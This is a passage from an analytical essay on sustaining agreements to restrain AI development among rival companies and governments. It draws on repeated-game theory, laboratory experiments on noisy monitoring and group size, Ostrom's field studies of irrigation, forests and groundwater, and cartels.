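Two AI companies might also breach an agreement together, for example by pooling their chips for a secret training run. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies how agreements can deter groups as well as individuals. In its example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Each of them values being left out at 1, one possible roommate at 2 and the other at 3. Bella rooms with Ann, whom she values at 2, and Carol is left out. Bella and Carol would both gain by rooming together instead.

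The three can keep the arrangement stable by agreeing that if Bella and Carol break it, Ann will room with Carol from the next month on. Bella would get 3 for one month and then 1 a month instead of 2, so she refuses to break it if her δ is at least 0.5. Carol would end up with her favourite roommate. An agreement can therefore stop a plot by punishing just one of the plotters. This matters in a large group, because a hundred members could form about 10³⁰ groups, and nobody could design a punishment that hurt every member of each.

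Collective punishment usually fails this test. Ali and Liu find that when the punishment for a breach affects all players alike, they all have an interest in skipping it. The countries in Barrett's model face this problem. Penalties that transfer value between members avoid it, as they do under public monitoring.

Secret payments undo this advantage, because they let the plotters share the gains so that all of them want to go ahead. When the payments are public, the agreement can treat each plotter according to who paid whom. Inspectors of AI developers might therefore need to see the contracts and payments between companies as well as their training runs.

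## Laboratory experiments on noise and group size

The theory so far assumes that players work out their best strategy and expect the others to do the same. Experimenters have had people play many of these games, usually for money, to see what they do. Nobody can run an endless game in a laboratory, so after each round a computer ends the game with a fixed probability. A 10 percent chance of ending corresponds to a δ of 0.9. When a game ends, the subjects usually start another with a new partner, and they may play ten or more in a session.

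### Noise between two players

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, varied only the noise in a public signal. Their 240 subjects, recruited at Ohio State University, played in pairs with a δ of 0.9. Each player got 25 points per round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 28 and the other got 15. After each round, both players saw a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. The number didn't show which player had defected, and in most treatments it contained random error.

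The formula for the loss from false alarms, 1 − *g*/(*q*/*p* − 1), predicts the largest share of the gains from full cooperation that players who treat each other alike can achieve. Defecting gains a player 3 points and cooperation is worth 9, so *g* is 1/3. The ratio *q*/*p* is how many times as likely a very low number is after one defection as after none. The next table gives results as a share of the gains from full cooperation, leaving out each session's early games.

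| Treatment | *q*/*p* | Best possible in theory | What subjects achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 1 | 0.85 |
| Low noise | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium noise | 1.65 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High noise | 1.22 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round, no noise | – | 0 | 0.42 |

Cooperation fell at every step as noise increased, but much less steeply than the theory predicts. Some earlier experiments had not found this decline. Subjects did worse than they could have when there was little noise, but with a lot of noise they did better than self-interested players could in any symmetric equilibrium. Even pairs that saw no signal got about a quarter of the gains from cooperation, which no threat can explain, because neither player could find out what the other did. Some of the cooperation at every noise level probably comes from goodwill or habit,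 which would be a poor basis for an agreement between rival companies.

Most subjects cooperated if the last number was above some cutoff and defected otherwise. They tolerated lower numbers when the signal was noisier.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, studied accidental moves instead of blurred signals, with 384 subjects at a Harvard laboratory. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner a larger benefit. With a fixed probability, the computer reversed the player's choice. The player learned of the reversal, but the partner saw only the resulting move and couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection. Games lasted about eight rounds on average.

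When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, subjects cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent when one move in sixteen was reversed, and 59 percent when one in eight was. The lower error rate did no measurable harm, seemingly because subjects became more tolerant of defection. After a partner's first defection, 42 percent kept cooperating when there were no errors, compared with 77 percent at the lower error rate and 66 percent at the higher one. Subjects in games with errors were also more willing to resume cooperation after it had broken down.

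This leniency makes sense because, at the higher error rate, a partner who always tries to cooperate has about a two-in-three chance of defecting by accident at least once in eight rounds. A player who never forgave would therefore lose most good partners. But one of the most common strategies, punishing only after two defections in a row, can be exploited by defecting every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that it was not an equilibrium in any of their treatments. A treaty that excused every isolated alarm would have the same weakness, because developers could space out their breaches. A harsher rule, which ends cooperation for good after two consecutive rounds with a defection, was an equilibrium when the benefit was four times the cost.

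The size of the benefit mattered too. With one move in eight reversed and a benefit only 1.5 times the cost, no equilibrium supports cooperation, and subjects cooperated 32 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49 percent when the benefit was twice the cost and 61 percent when it was 2.5 times. (Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications.)

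Cooperation should be much harder under private monitoring, because the simplest threats fail when each player sees something different. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this on 206 subjects at New York University, again with a δ of 0.9. In the first treatment, players saw each other's moves accurately. In the second, both players saw the same two reports, one on each player, and each report was wrong 10 percent of the time. In the third, each player saw only the report on the other.

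| Monitoring | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public, 10% errors | 73% | 58% |
| Private, 10% errors | 61% | 46% |

These figures come from the last four games of each session. Over all rounds, subjects cooperated significantly more under public than under perfect monitoring, which is the opposite of what Aoyagi and Fréchette found when they introduced a little noise. Cooperation under private monitoring did not differ significantly from either. Subjects again coped by being lenient. If the pairs under public monitoring had stopped cooperating for good after the first bad report on either player, they would have achieved only 37 percent of the value of full cooperation. The main cooperative strategies allowed for a single bad report under both kinds of noise, but not under perfect monitoring. In the version published in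 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes of strategy reduce the damage from noise.

However, people don't seem to use the strategies that theorists devised for private monitoring. In Ely and Välimäki's equilibrium, players have to react more strongly to bad signals when the signals are noisier, because a breach then changes the odds of a bad signal less. But in an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama, which Aoyagi and colleagues discuss, subjects reacted more strongly when signals were accurate.

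Private monitoring may also have been easier in the New York experiment than it would be between governments. After every game, the experimenters showed both players the full history of moves and signals. Subjects could learn from it how often a bad report had been a false alarm, whereas two spy agencies would never be shown such a record.

Pearce and colleagues' warning that quick responses to noisy information can do harm also has some experimental support. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had pairs of firms choose their output while seeing only a noisy price, and varied how long each firm had to wait before changing its output. Quick reactions normally help firms collude, but that advantage disappeared when prices were noisy.

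### Strangers in larger groups

Cooperation is easier with only two players, since each knows whom to blame and will meet the same partner again. In 2009, John Duffy and Jack Ochs compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14 that lacked both advantages, because members met at random each round and saw only their current partner's move. Cooperation emerged only in the fixed pairs. It fell almost to zero in the randomly matched groups, although, as Aoyagi and colleagues recount, the threat of spreading defection could in theory have sustained it there. Later experiments found that randomly matched players could sometimes cooperate under this threat, but only in very small groups.

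In *Money and Trust Among Strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) tested cooperation in groups of up to 32 people. Subjects had repeated chances to help an anonymous partner at a cost to themselves, in the hope that another stranger would help them later. They helped 71 percent of the time in fixed pairs but only 28 percent of the time in groups of 32. The researchers held monitoring and the payoffs from cooperation constant across group sizes, so neither worse information nor smaller rewards can explain the drop. They note that a social norm could have supported full cooperation in every group. In a larger group, though, each member has to trust more people to know the norm and follow it.

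The experimenters then handed out tokens that had no value of their own. Subjects began to demand a token for helping and to give one when they received help, and cooperation no longer declined in larger groups. A token is a crude record. Its holder has probably helped somebody, so a stranger can decide whether to help without knowing the holder's history. In Bigoni, Camera and Casari's *Partners or Strangers?*, subjects could choose between partnerships and large groups with higher potential payoffs, and few wanted the large groups unless they had money. Those who joined anyway mostly stopped cooperating until a stable monetary system emerged. These results support the theoretical case for a public register, although a token is much harder to falsify than an inspection report.

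### Contributions in groups of up to a hundred

The experiments on strangers suggest that Hume and Olson were right, but public-goods experiments complicate that conclusion. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 such experiments, with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student received 50 tokens per round, usually for ten rounds. Students earned 1 cent for each token they kept, while each token contributed paid every member of the group, including the contributor, 0.75, 0.30 or 0.03 cents, depending on the treatment. The group earns the most if everyone contributes every token, but each member earns more by keeping all of their own, whatever the others do.

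In experiments by Isaac and colleagues, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when each unit contributed returned 0.30 to every member. At a return of 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. Contributions in groups of 40 declined steeply only at a return of 0.03.

To explain this, they calculated how much the others must contribute for a contributor to be better off than if nobody contributed. The table shows the average contribution needed from each of the others, as a percentage of the contributor's own.

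| Group size | Return of 0.75 | Return of 0.30 | Return of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 78% | – |
| 10 | 4% | 26% | – |
| 40 | 0.9% | 6% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2% | – |

Contributions were lowest where a contributor needed nearly everyone else to contribute too. In a group of four with a return of 0.30, a single free rider can leave the other three worse off than if nobody had contributed. Even if all four contribute everything, each gains only 10 cents per round. In a group of 100 with the same return, each would gain $14.50, and a contributor breaks even if a few others contribute. This explanation doesn't fit every comparison, since raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 had no clear effect in the largest groups, but the differences in the table are also tiny for those groups.

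An earlier paper, *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), found that larger groups do worse if each member's return shrinks as the group grows. In the shared-safety case above, the return is 1/1.5, or 0.67, in a group of any size. The students' behaviour suggests that group size alone would not discourage people from contributing in such a case. But if safety depends mainly on the most reckless developer, one more careful developer adds little protection for anyone, and the return could be closer to 0.03.

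To gather groups of 100, Isaac and colleagues gave most subjects up to three points of course credit instead of cash and let them make their decisions over days or weeks. Anyone who missed a round automatically contributed nothing. In the groups of 100, 35 to 45 percent of members were absent in the later rounds, so the average contribution of 30 to 40 percent understates what the active members gave. The researchers also ran three groups of 40 for cash, at more than $900 each, and contributions were even higher, so the course credit does not explain the large groups' generosity.

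But nobody monitored these students individually or penalized them, and they knew which round would be the last. The experiments measure how willing people are to contribute without enforcement, and that willingness fell over time. In two groups of ten that played for 40 rounds, average contributions fell from 57.5 percent to 6.8 percent. In another group of ten, which played for 60 rounds, they fell from 51 percent to 19 percent.

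### Why markets give a different answer

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler studied markets with two, three, four and five firms in 2004. Each subject ran a firm and chose its output for 25 rounds. In markets with two firms, the firms sometimes held back output to keep the price up. Markets with three firms produced roughly what they would have without cooperation, and markets with four or five never colluded. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several other studies, most of which also found less collusion with more firms. In one, by Miguel Fonseca and colleagues, output became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four and again from four to two, as long as the firms could not talk to each other.

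Isaac and colleagues' groups resemble the earlier shared-safety case, while a market is closer to the contest for a fixed prize. In the textbook case, where the price falls steadily as output rises and production costs nothing, a firm that cheats on a two-firm cartel raises its profit by 12.5 percent for one round. In a five-firm cartel, it gains 80 percent. The public-goods and market experiments are therefore consistent with each other, because groups cope with growth when each member's return on restraint holds steady but struggle when that return shrinks.

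However, incentives alone don't explain why collusion collapsed so quickly between two firms and four. In the same textbook case, the threat of permanently returning to ordinary competition deters cheating if δ is at least 0.53 with two firms, 0.61 with four and 0.64 with five, which is a gradual rise. A more likely cause is that the firms had to find a shared plan without talking. Fonseca and Normann tested this in 2012 with firms that set prices. Talking raised profits for every number of firms, and medium-sized markets gained the most. Firms that had talked also kept colluding after the experimenters cut off communication. AI developers and governments can talk, so the experiments without communication probably understate their prospects of cooperating.

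### Punishing on doubtful evidence

In a market experiment without communication, a subject can punish a cheat only by producing more, which hurts the whole group. In other experiments, subjects can pay to reduce the earnings of one chosen member. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter made this design famous around 2000 by showing that this punishment sharply raises contributions when everyone can see how much each member gave.

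In a 2010 experiment by Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni, subjects knew that the reports of each other's contributions might be wrong, but they kept punishing each other. Once the noise was more than trivial, punishment no longer produced high contributions, and it left groups worse off than groups that could not punish.

A 2012 experiment by Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner gave punishment more time to work by running for 50 rounds. In the noisy version, the public record showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10 percent of the time. Giving subjects the usual power to punish there lowered their net earnings, even in the long run, while a much harsher form of punishment returned earnings to about their level without punishment. When the record was accurate, earnings rose with the severity of punishment.

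In theory, an error rate of 10 percent needn't be so costly. If the record identifies everyone who contributes nothing, the smallest penalty that deters free riding costs an honest member, on average, only a ninth of what free riding would gain. But in these experiments no central authority sets the penalty. Several members may punish the same person while a real free rider escapes, and people who feel wronged may take revenge. Each punishment also destroys some of both the punisher's and the target's money. A fine that an inspectorate collects and shares among the other members destroys no money, so these experiments are much stronger evidence against leaving punishment to individual members than against targeted sanctions in general.

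Two further studies examined group size. Jeffrey Carpenter found in 2007 that large groups contributed at least as much as small ones, because their members punished about as much. Contributions fell when each member could see fewer of the others. In 2015, Catherine Roux and Thöni added targeted punishment to markets in which firms set their output. Without it, collusion declined as the number of firms grew, which is the familiar pattern. When firms could punish a particular rival, larger markets colluded too. This is close to a test of Sugaya and Wolitzky's prediction that large groups need targeted sanctions. However, the prediction concerns groups in which honest members have accidents, and these firms could see exactly what each rival had produced.

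A full test would need larger groups than most laboratories use. With the accident rate and breach gain from the earlier table, collective punishment requires a δ of at least 0.44 for ten members and 0.84 for a hundred. In a game that continues with probability 0.75, the threat of abandoning cooperation should therefore sustain cooperation among ten people but not among a hundred, while penalties on individuals should work for both. Isaac and colleagues used classes to assemble groups of a hundred, so groups of that size are feasible.

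### Students, small stakes and short games

Experimenters can change one thing at a time in a laboratory, so when noise rises and cooperation falls in otherwise identical games, the noise is very likely the cause. The percentages generalize much less well. Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that encourage cooperation, and their subjects achieved 42 percent of the possible gains even with a new partner every round. In an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó with less favourable payoffs, subjects playing one-shot games ended up cooperating little more than 5 percent of the time.

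Nearly all the subjects were students playing for modest sums. Those in the Harvard experiment earned $22 on average and typically took 1.3 seconds to make a decision. A government deciding whether to start a secret training run would take longer and have analysts to advise it, which might bring its behaviour closer to the theory. It might also be less forgiving than the students, who did not risk losing a company or a war. Sceptics of AI agreements worry most about a breach that lets one player win outright and end the game, which was not possible in these experiments.

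Practice may matter even more. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, average payoffs in the first game were almost identical at every level of noise. Subjects then learned to cooperate where cooperation can last in theory and to defect where it can't, with most of the difference appearing by the third game. AI developers would be playing their first game, with no chance to start again with a new partner.

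Cooperation can also take longer to develop than a short experiment lasts. Earlier research found that markets which look fiercely competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods slowly become collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth confirmed this for markets with two firms. With four firms, none of their markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the level of ordinary competition throughout.

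## Field studies of shared forests, fisheries and water

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared irrigation canals under their own rules for at least 550 years, and probably close to 1,000. They have more at stake than students in a laboratory experiment, because a farmer who steals water in a dry summer may save a whole season's crop. The water is a common-pool resource, meaning that many people draw on it, whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest, and it is hard to keep anyone out. Forests, pastures, fisheries and groundwater are common-pool resources too, and researchers have described thousands of cases of people sharing them.

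In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom asked how people keep such agreements when neither a private owner nor the state enforces them from day to day. Her main cases are mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She chose these arrangements because they had lasted, and the youngest was more than 100 years old.

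Their specific rules have little in common, but Ostrom found that they all share seven features and that the larger ones share an eighth. She called these design principles. The resource has clear boundaries, and it is clear who may use it. The rules on how much people may take suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more work or money. Most users have a say in changing the rules. The monitors are users or answer to the users. Penalties start low and rise for serious or repeated offences. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government lets them make their own rules. In the larger systems, small units run their own affairs inside bigger ones, an arrangement Ostrom calls nested enterprises.

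### Who watches whom in Valencia

The Turia river feeds eight main canals that irrigate 16,000 hectares around Valencia. More than 80 percent of the farms are smaller than a hectare, so thousands of farmers depend on the same river. Seven of the canals have their own self-governing irrigation communities.

When water is short, as it usually is, the farmers along a channel take turns in a fixed order. When the water reaches them, they may take as much as their crops need, as long as they waste none. Anyone who isn't ready has to wait for the next round, so the next farmer in line is usually close by and will notice if the current one keeps a gate open too long. The current farmer will also notice if the next one starts early. This monitoring takes almost no extra effort, because both would be there anyway.

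The farmers pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals. The ditch-riders work for a syndic, an elected chief executive who must farm land on the same canal. The farmers also watch these officials, and can take a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic to the Water Tribunal, which meets every Thursday outside a door of Valencia's cathedral. The syndics of the seven canals hear the case in public, without lawyers, and rule on it at once. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

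Castellón had a similar system and about 1,000 irrigators, and its surviving records show 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that the irrigators had some 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, against about 200 recorded thefts, or 0.8 percent. The true rate must have been higher, since some thefts would have gone undetected. But even if guards and neighbours missed nine thefts in ten, farmers would have stolen water at only 8 percent of their opportunities.

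The fines in Castellón were a few pennies at most, far too little to deter a desperate farmer. By the earlier calculation for audits, if stolen water saved a crop worth 100 and the thief had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to be 200 to deter the theft.

Ostrom's explanation is that most people will keep to the rules as long as they are confident that most others do. Frequent small fines reassure them that the guards are catching offenders. Offenders also lose some standing with neighbours whose families will farm beside theirs for generations. Repeat offenders face harsher penalties. In the Japanese villages, penalties ranged from giving the guard some sake to ostracism and, in extreme cases, banishment. An agreement that copied only the small fines would leave out much of the deterrent.

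Small fines also do less harm when the rule-breaker has a good excuse. During the 1930s depression, nearly everyone in one Japanese village sneaked into the common forest at night to cut trees. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and thought the hardship would pass, and the thieves took only what they badly needed. The forest survived, but the villagers would have destroyed it if they had ended all cooperation at the first breach. Like the subjects in the noisy experiments, they did better by being lenient.

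Villagers were much stricter when a single breach could do great harm. During a severe drought in Shiwa, another Japanese village, a farmer could have ruined others by breaking a dike to get water. Every adult man joined the night patrols, partly to watch one another. An agreement to restrain AI development would need similarly strict monitoring if one secret training run could be decisive, but could be more lenient if the danger builds up gradually.

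### Small units inside large ones

Murcia's irrigation system has 13,300 farms, the most of any Spanish system for which Ostrom gives a count. The farms belong to about 30 irrigation communities, which average roughly 440 farms each. Farmers on each section of canal usually nominate the guard who patrols it. A court of five syndics and two inspectors, drawn by lot each month from all the communities, hears disputes.

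A federation of nine irrigation societies in the Philippines works on a smaller scale but asks much more of its members. Every rainy season, the Bacarra-Vintar river destroys the federation's 100-metre dam, sometimes three or four times. Several hundred people then spend about a week rebuilding it from bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The federation, which had 431 shareholders in 1980, divided the dam into seven sections and gave each to a work team from one or more of the societies, so everyone could see which team was falling behind. It left the societies to deal with their own absentees rather than trying to monitor every shareholder at the dam. Members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid work in 1980 and turned up for about 94 percent of them.

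Such a structure can help because collective punishment, as calculated earlier, works well for ten members but fails for a thousand. If the thousand split into a hundred units of ten, and each unit were punished only for its own members' breaches, each unit could do as well as the group of ten.

Nesting requires a hundred separate findings instead of one, so it doesn't remove the need for more information in a larger group. It also requires a penalty that hurts one unit and spares the others. An irrigation community can close the gate to a single channel, but no one can withhold a safer world from one group of AI developers, so the penalty would have to withhold something else, such as access to chips.

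Alicante has 2,400 farms and a single irrigation community rather than nested ones. The community's employees open and close every farmer's gate and account for the water from the reservoir onwards. After each round of watering, the community posts a notice listing every irrigator and how much water they received. This is close to the public register of conduct that, in theory, helps strangers cooperate. But a centrally controlled system is vulnerable to outside takeover. The Spanish crown took over Alicante's dam in 1739 and returned it in 1840, and the farmers could not choose their own officers for another 25 years. Valencia's farmers avoided this risk for centuries because they had no large dam.

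### Testing the principles on failures as well as successes

Long-lived agreements may share a feature that does not help them last. For example, if four fifths of all irrigation systems had elected officials, about four fifths of those that lasted would have them even if elections made no difference. Ostrom also studied failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, but a proper test of which features matter needs many more cases.

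Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies and coded 77 cases from them, many of which had failed. They split three of the principles in two, then recorded which principles were present in each case and whether users had managed the resource successfully over the long term. The table gives the number of successes among cases with and without each principle.

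| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
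| Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government lets users organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common where a given feature was present, and the sharpest contrast concerns whom the monitors answer to. Cox and colleagues discuss two Nepalese forest communities that both had paid guards. In one, villagers paid and supervised the guards, and timber cutting stayed under control. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no part in supervising them, and overcutting was becoming a problem.

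Communities also rarely succeeded when it was unclear who was entitled to use the resource. This is a problem for agreements with many holdouts, since members who can't exclude outsiders may restrain themselves for the outsiders' benefit. But the boundary can be flexible. Some herders in the Sahel have overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as they go, without opening the land to everyone.

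The evidence for nesting is the weakest in the table, and the difference could be due to chance. But nesting should matter mainly in large systems, and the table mixes large and small ones, so it doesn't show whether nesting helps the large ones.

Even the clearer results are correlations. The coding relied on the original researchers' judgements, and a researcher who knows that a system works may be more likely to say its rules suit local conditions. Cases with one of the features probably tend to have several, so the table can't show which of them matters most. The sample also comes from published studies, and many cases had no usable information on some features. But studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them about as strongly as studies that set out to test them, so researchers' loyalty to the theory can't explain much of the pattern.

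### Why middling groups can do best

Olson's argument implies that small groups should look after forests better than large ones, and the field evidence for this is mixed. Amy Poteete and Ostrom reviewed research on forest users in 2004 and, according to Forests News' *The riddle of when rules and rights conserve forests*, concluded that smaller, more homogeneous groups sometimes do better and large, varied groups sometimes do. *Determinants and impact of local institutions for common resource management*, a study of 37 villages in Rajasthan, reports a positive effect of population in its analysis of why the villages differed in their institutions and collective action.

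Two studies found that medium-sized groups did best. One of them, published by Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal in 2001, covered 28 forest councils in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya. The councils can hire guards to keep people from taking too much wood and fodder, and medium-sized groups were more likely to do so than small or large ones. Agrawal and Goyal argue that this is because a group can't hire a fraction of a guard and because it is hard to exclude people who don't pay for the guards.

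To see how this produces a middling optimum, suppose a guard costs 300 a year and each household will pay up to 10. A village of fewer than 30 households can't afford a guard even if everyone pays. But suppose also that the share of households that pay falls as the village grows, because non-payers are harder to spot, and that it equals 1 − N/200. The village then raises

10 × N × (1 − N/200)

This is at least 300 when N is between 37 and 163. Smaller villages have too few households to reach 300, and in larger ones too many households don't pay.

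The upper limit disappears if someone can compel every household to pay, since revenue then grows in proportion to N. The lower limit disappears if members are rich enough. A few leading AI companies could easily pay for an inspectorate, so the difficulty that small villages face is of little relevance to them. The difficulty of collecting payment from many members is more relevant to an agreement among hundreds of developers.

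In China's Wolong Nature Reserve, groups of households jointly monitor parcels of forest. Wu Yang and colleagues reported in 2013 that groups of intermediate size put in the most effort and had the largest gains in forest cover. They attribute this to opposing effects of size. In a larger group, for example, each household has more reason to leave the work to others, but there are also more people to patrol and put pressure on shirkers. This could help explain why studies disagree about the effect of group size, since the result depends on whether they compare medium groups with smaller or larger ones.

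None of these researchers assigned group sizes at random. A rich forest may support a larger village and also give people more reason to guard it, so an apparent effect of group size may be due to the forest's quality. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, as those in Wolong did, but not for others. The Kumaon study covered only 28 councils, so chance could also have affected its result more.

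*Group size in social-ecological systems* (Casari and Tagliapietra, 2018) examines centuries of records from hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that held forests and pastures in common. Average group size hardly changed in about six centuries, although the region's population more than doubled, according to Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*. Groups that grew too large split into two or more independent ones. Comparing surviving groups therefore understates the harm that size can do, because many groups in difficulty had already split.

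The Alpine records fit both rival hypotheses about how group size affects cooperation. They suggest that a single group can grow too large to cooperate, but that a growing population can keep cooperating by reorganising. Some large groups kept one formal organisation and divided it into layers instead of splitting. AI developers could adopt layers more easily than they could split into separate groups. Two villages can each take half of a pasture, but a catastrophe at one developer could harm people everywhere, so separate agreements would still leave each group exposed to catastrophes in the others.

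### Guards, patrols and randomised trials

Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied a larger sample of 178 groups of forest users in 2005. Regular monitoring and enforcement of the rules were associated with forests in better condition, and mattered more than whether the users trusted each other, had a formal organisation or depended heavily on the forest. *Forest commons and local enforcement*, which used data from nine countries, likewise found that forests were more likely to regenerate where local enforcement was stronger. This held after allowing for the number of users, the size of the forest and its commercial importance.

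Such results may overstate what guards achieve if people are more willing to guard a healthy forest. Cox and colleagues describe an earlier Kumaon study in which forests were in better condition the more months a guard had worked. But in a 2006 study of 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition. They thought villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in poor condition, so comparisons like these could also understate what guards achieve.

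Some groups also monitor more willingly than others. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld 2010) compared 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia, using an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was one of the main ways these people got others to follow the rules. This supports Ostrom's view that people who comply only if others do have a reason to monitor them. It also suggests that monitoring works less well in groups where few people are inclined to cooperate.

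Randomised trials remove much of the uncertainty about cause and effect. Tara Slough and colleagues coordinated trials in six countries in which 400 communities, chosen at random, got help to start monitoring a shared resource, while 347 others did not. Most of the 400 monitored regularly over the following year. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a brief from the research network behind the trials, reports that people in the monitoring communities used significantly less of the resource, knew more about its management and were more satisfied with it. The average effects were modest, but the trials show that monitoring introduced by outsiders can bring some benefit, which studies of institutions that communities created themselves could not establish.

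The results varied with how easily people could see the resource and organise themselves. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few of the 80 communities assigned to monitor their shared groundwater in the Brazilian trial took up the practice, even though the researchers had prepared the programme carefully. Communities were less likely to take it up when their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. The trial provides little evidence about the effect of monitoring groundwater, because so little monitoring took place.

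Better cooperation may not be enough to improve a shared resource. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) reports a randomised trial in Namibia of a four-year programme to help communities manage shared grazing land and cattle. The programme led to large, lasting improvements on eight of thirteen measures of attitudes and behaviour, but its effects on the land, the cattle and household finances were nil or negative. One likely reason is that the communities couldn't control grazing by herds outside the programme. If so, herders outside the agreement undid the benefits of the members' cooperation.

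An agreement is also easier to monitor when it limits something people can count. Since 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel has forbidden its citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. Everyone can count cows, and the official who enforced the rule kept half of the fines. A limit on how much grass each cow ate would have been much harder to enforce. Similarly, a cap on the number of chips in a training run is easier to monitor than a limit on what researchers may discover.

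### A race among companies and cities

The strongest reason to doubt that these findings apply to AI is that villagers differ so much from rival firms. Villagers know each other, expect their grandchildren to be neighbours and can often see what everyone is taking. Cox and colleagues discuss the work of Frances Cleaver, who found villagers in Zimbabwe who preferred long negotiations to penalties and managed their water through ties of family, church and shared labour. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* finds that groups achieve the best forest outcomes when they have both formal rules and cooperative values, and that neither is enough alone. Competing AI companies may be able to write formal rules but lack cooperative values.

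One of Ostrom's cases comes much closer to a technology race. In the first half of the twentieth century, companies, cities and landowners around Los Angeles were pumping water from underground basins faster than rain could refill them. Nobody could see how much water was left or how much the others took. A rival could pump whatever water one of them left in the ground. California law made this worse, because a user could gain a legal right to the water by pumping it continuously. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it in court later.

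Everyone stood to lose from this, because if the water level near the coast fell too far, the sea would seep in and eventually ruin the basin. Ostrom puts the cost of replacing the storage that one of the basins provided at about $3 billion. Yet suing the other users was risky. Landowners would get nothing if they sued before the basin ran short, but if they waited too long, a rival might already have acquired the right to the water.

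By the 1960s, the users had stopped the race to pump water in all the coastal basins. In several basins they sued and then negotiated a settlement that defined how much each could pump, while Orange County taxed pumping instead. Going to court also let users find out how much each had been taking, because a judge could appoint a watermaster to survey the basin at their shared expense. When William Blomquist went back to study the basins in the 1980s, the arrangements were still working and the basins were in much better condition.

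These users managed without a village's shared norms or a visible resource, but they needed a court that could make every one of them disclose its pumping and hold them to the settlement. Ostrom stresses that the users adopted limits on themselves through lawsuits, public hearings and elections, and that the court did not dictate the solution. Companies within one country could restrain AI development in a similar way if its courts or regulators had the power to examine their computing records. Governments have no such court above them, and an AI company, unlike a well, can move abroad. The pumping race also differed from AI development in that no user could hope to win outright, since the fastest pumper would get only a larger share of a basin that was filling with seawater.

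## Cartels: restraint among competitors who can cheat in secret

The users of the Los Angeles basins could ask a court to make their rivals disclose how much they pumped, but firms in a cartel have no such help. American and European law now bans nearly all cartels, so a member can't sue a partner that cheats. Many countries once allowed cartels, but even there, members generally assumed that no court would enforce the agreement, according to *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006).

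AI developers that agreed to hold back would be in a similar position. They are rivals who could all gain from restraint, but each could gain more by secretly breaking the agreement.

Cartels differ from agreements to restrain AI development mainly in that cartels harm the public. Between 1992 and 1997, a cartel of companies making graphite electrodes, which steel mills use to melt scrap, raised its American prices by more than half. Development restraint is meant to protect people outside the agreement, so its members could publish their rules and invite inspectors, and governments could help them instead of prosecuting them, though competition law may still get in the way of agreements between companies. But a cartel raises its members' profits almost at once, while the benefits of safer AI would appear more slowly and would also go to developers who hadn't joined.

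### How long cartels last and why they end

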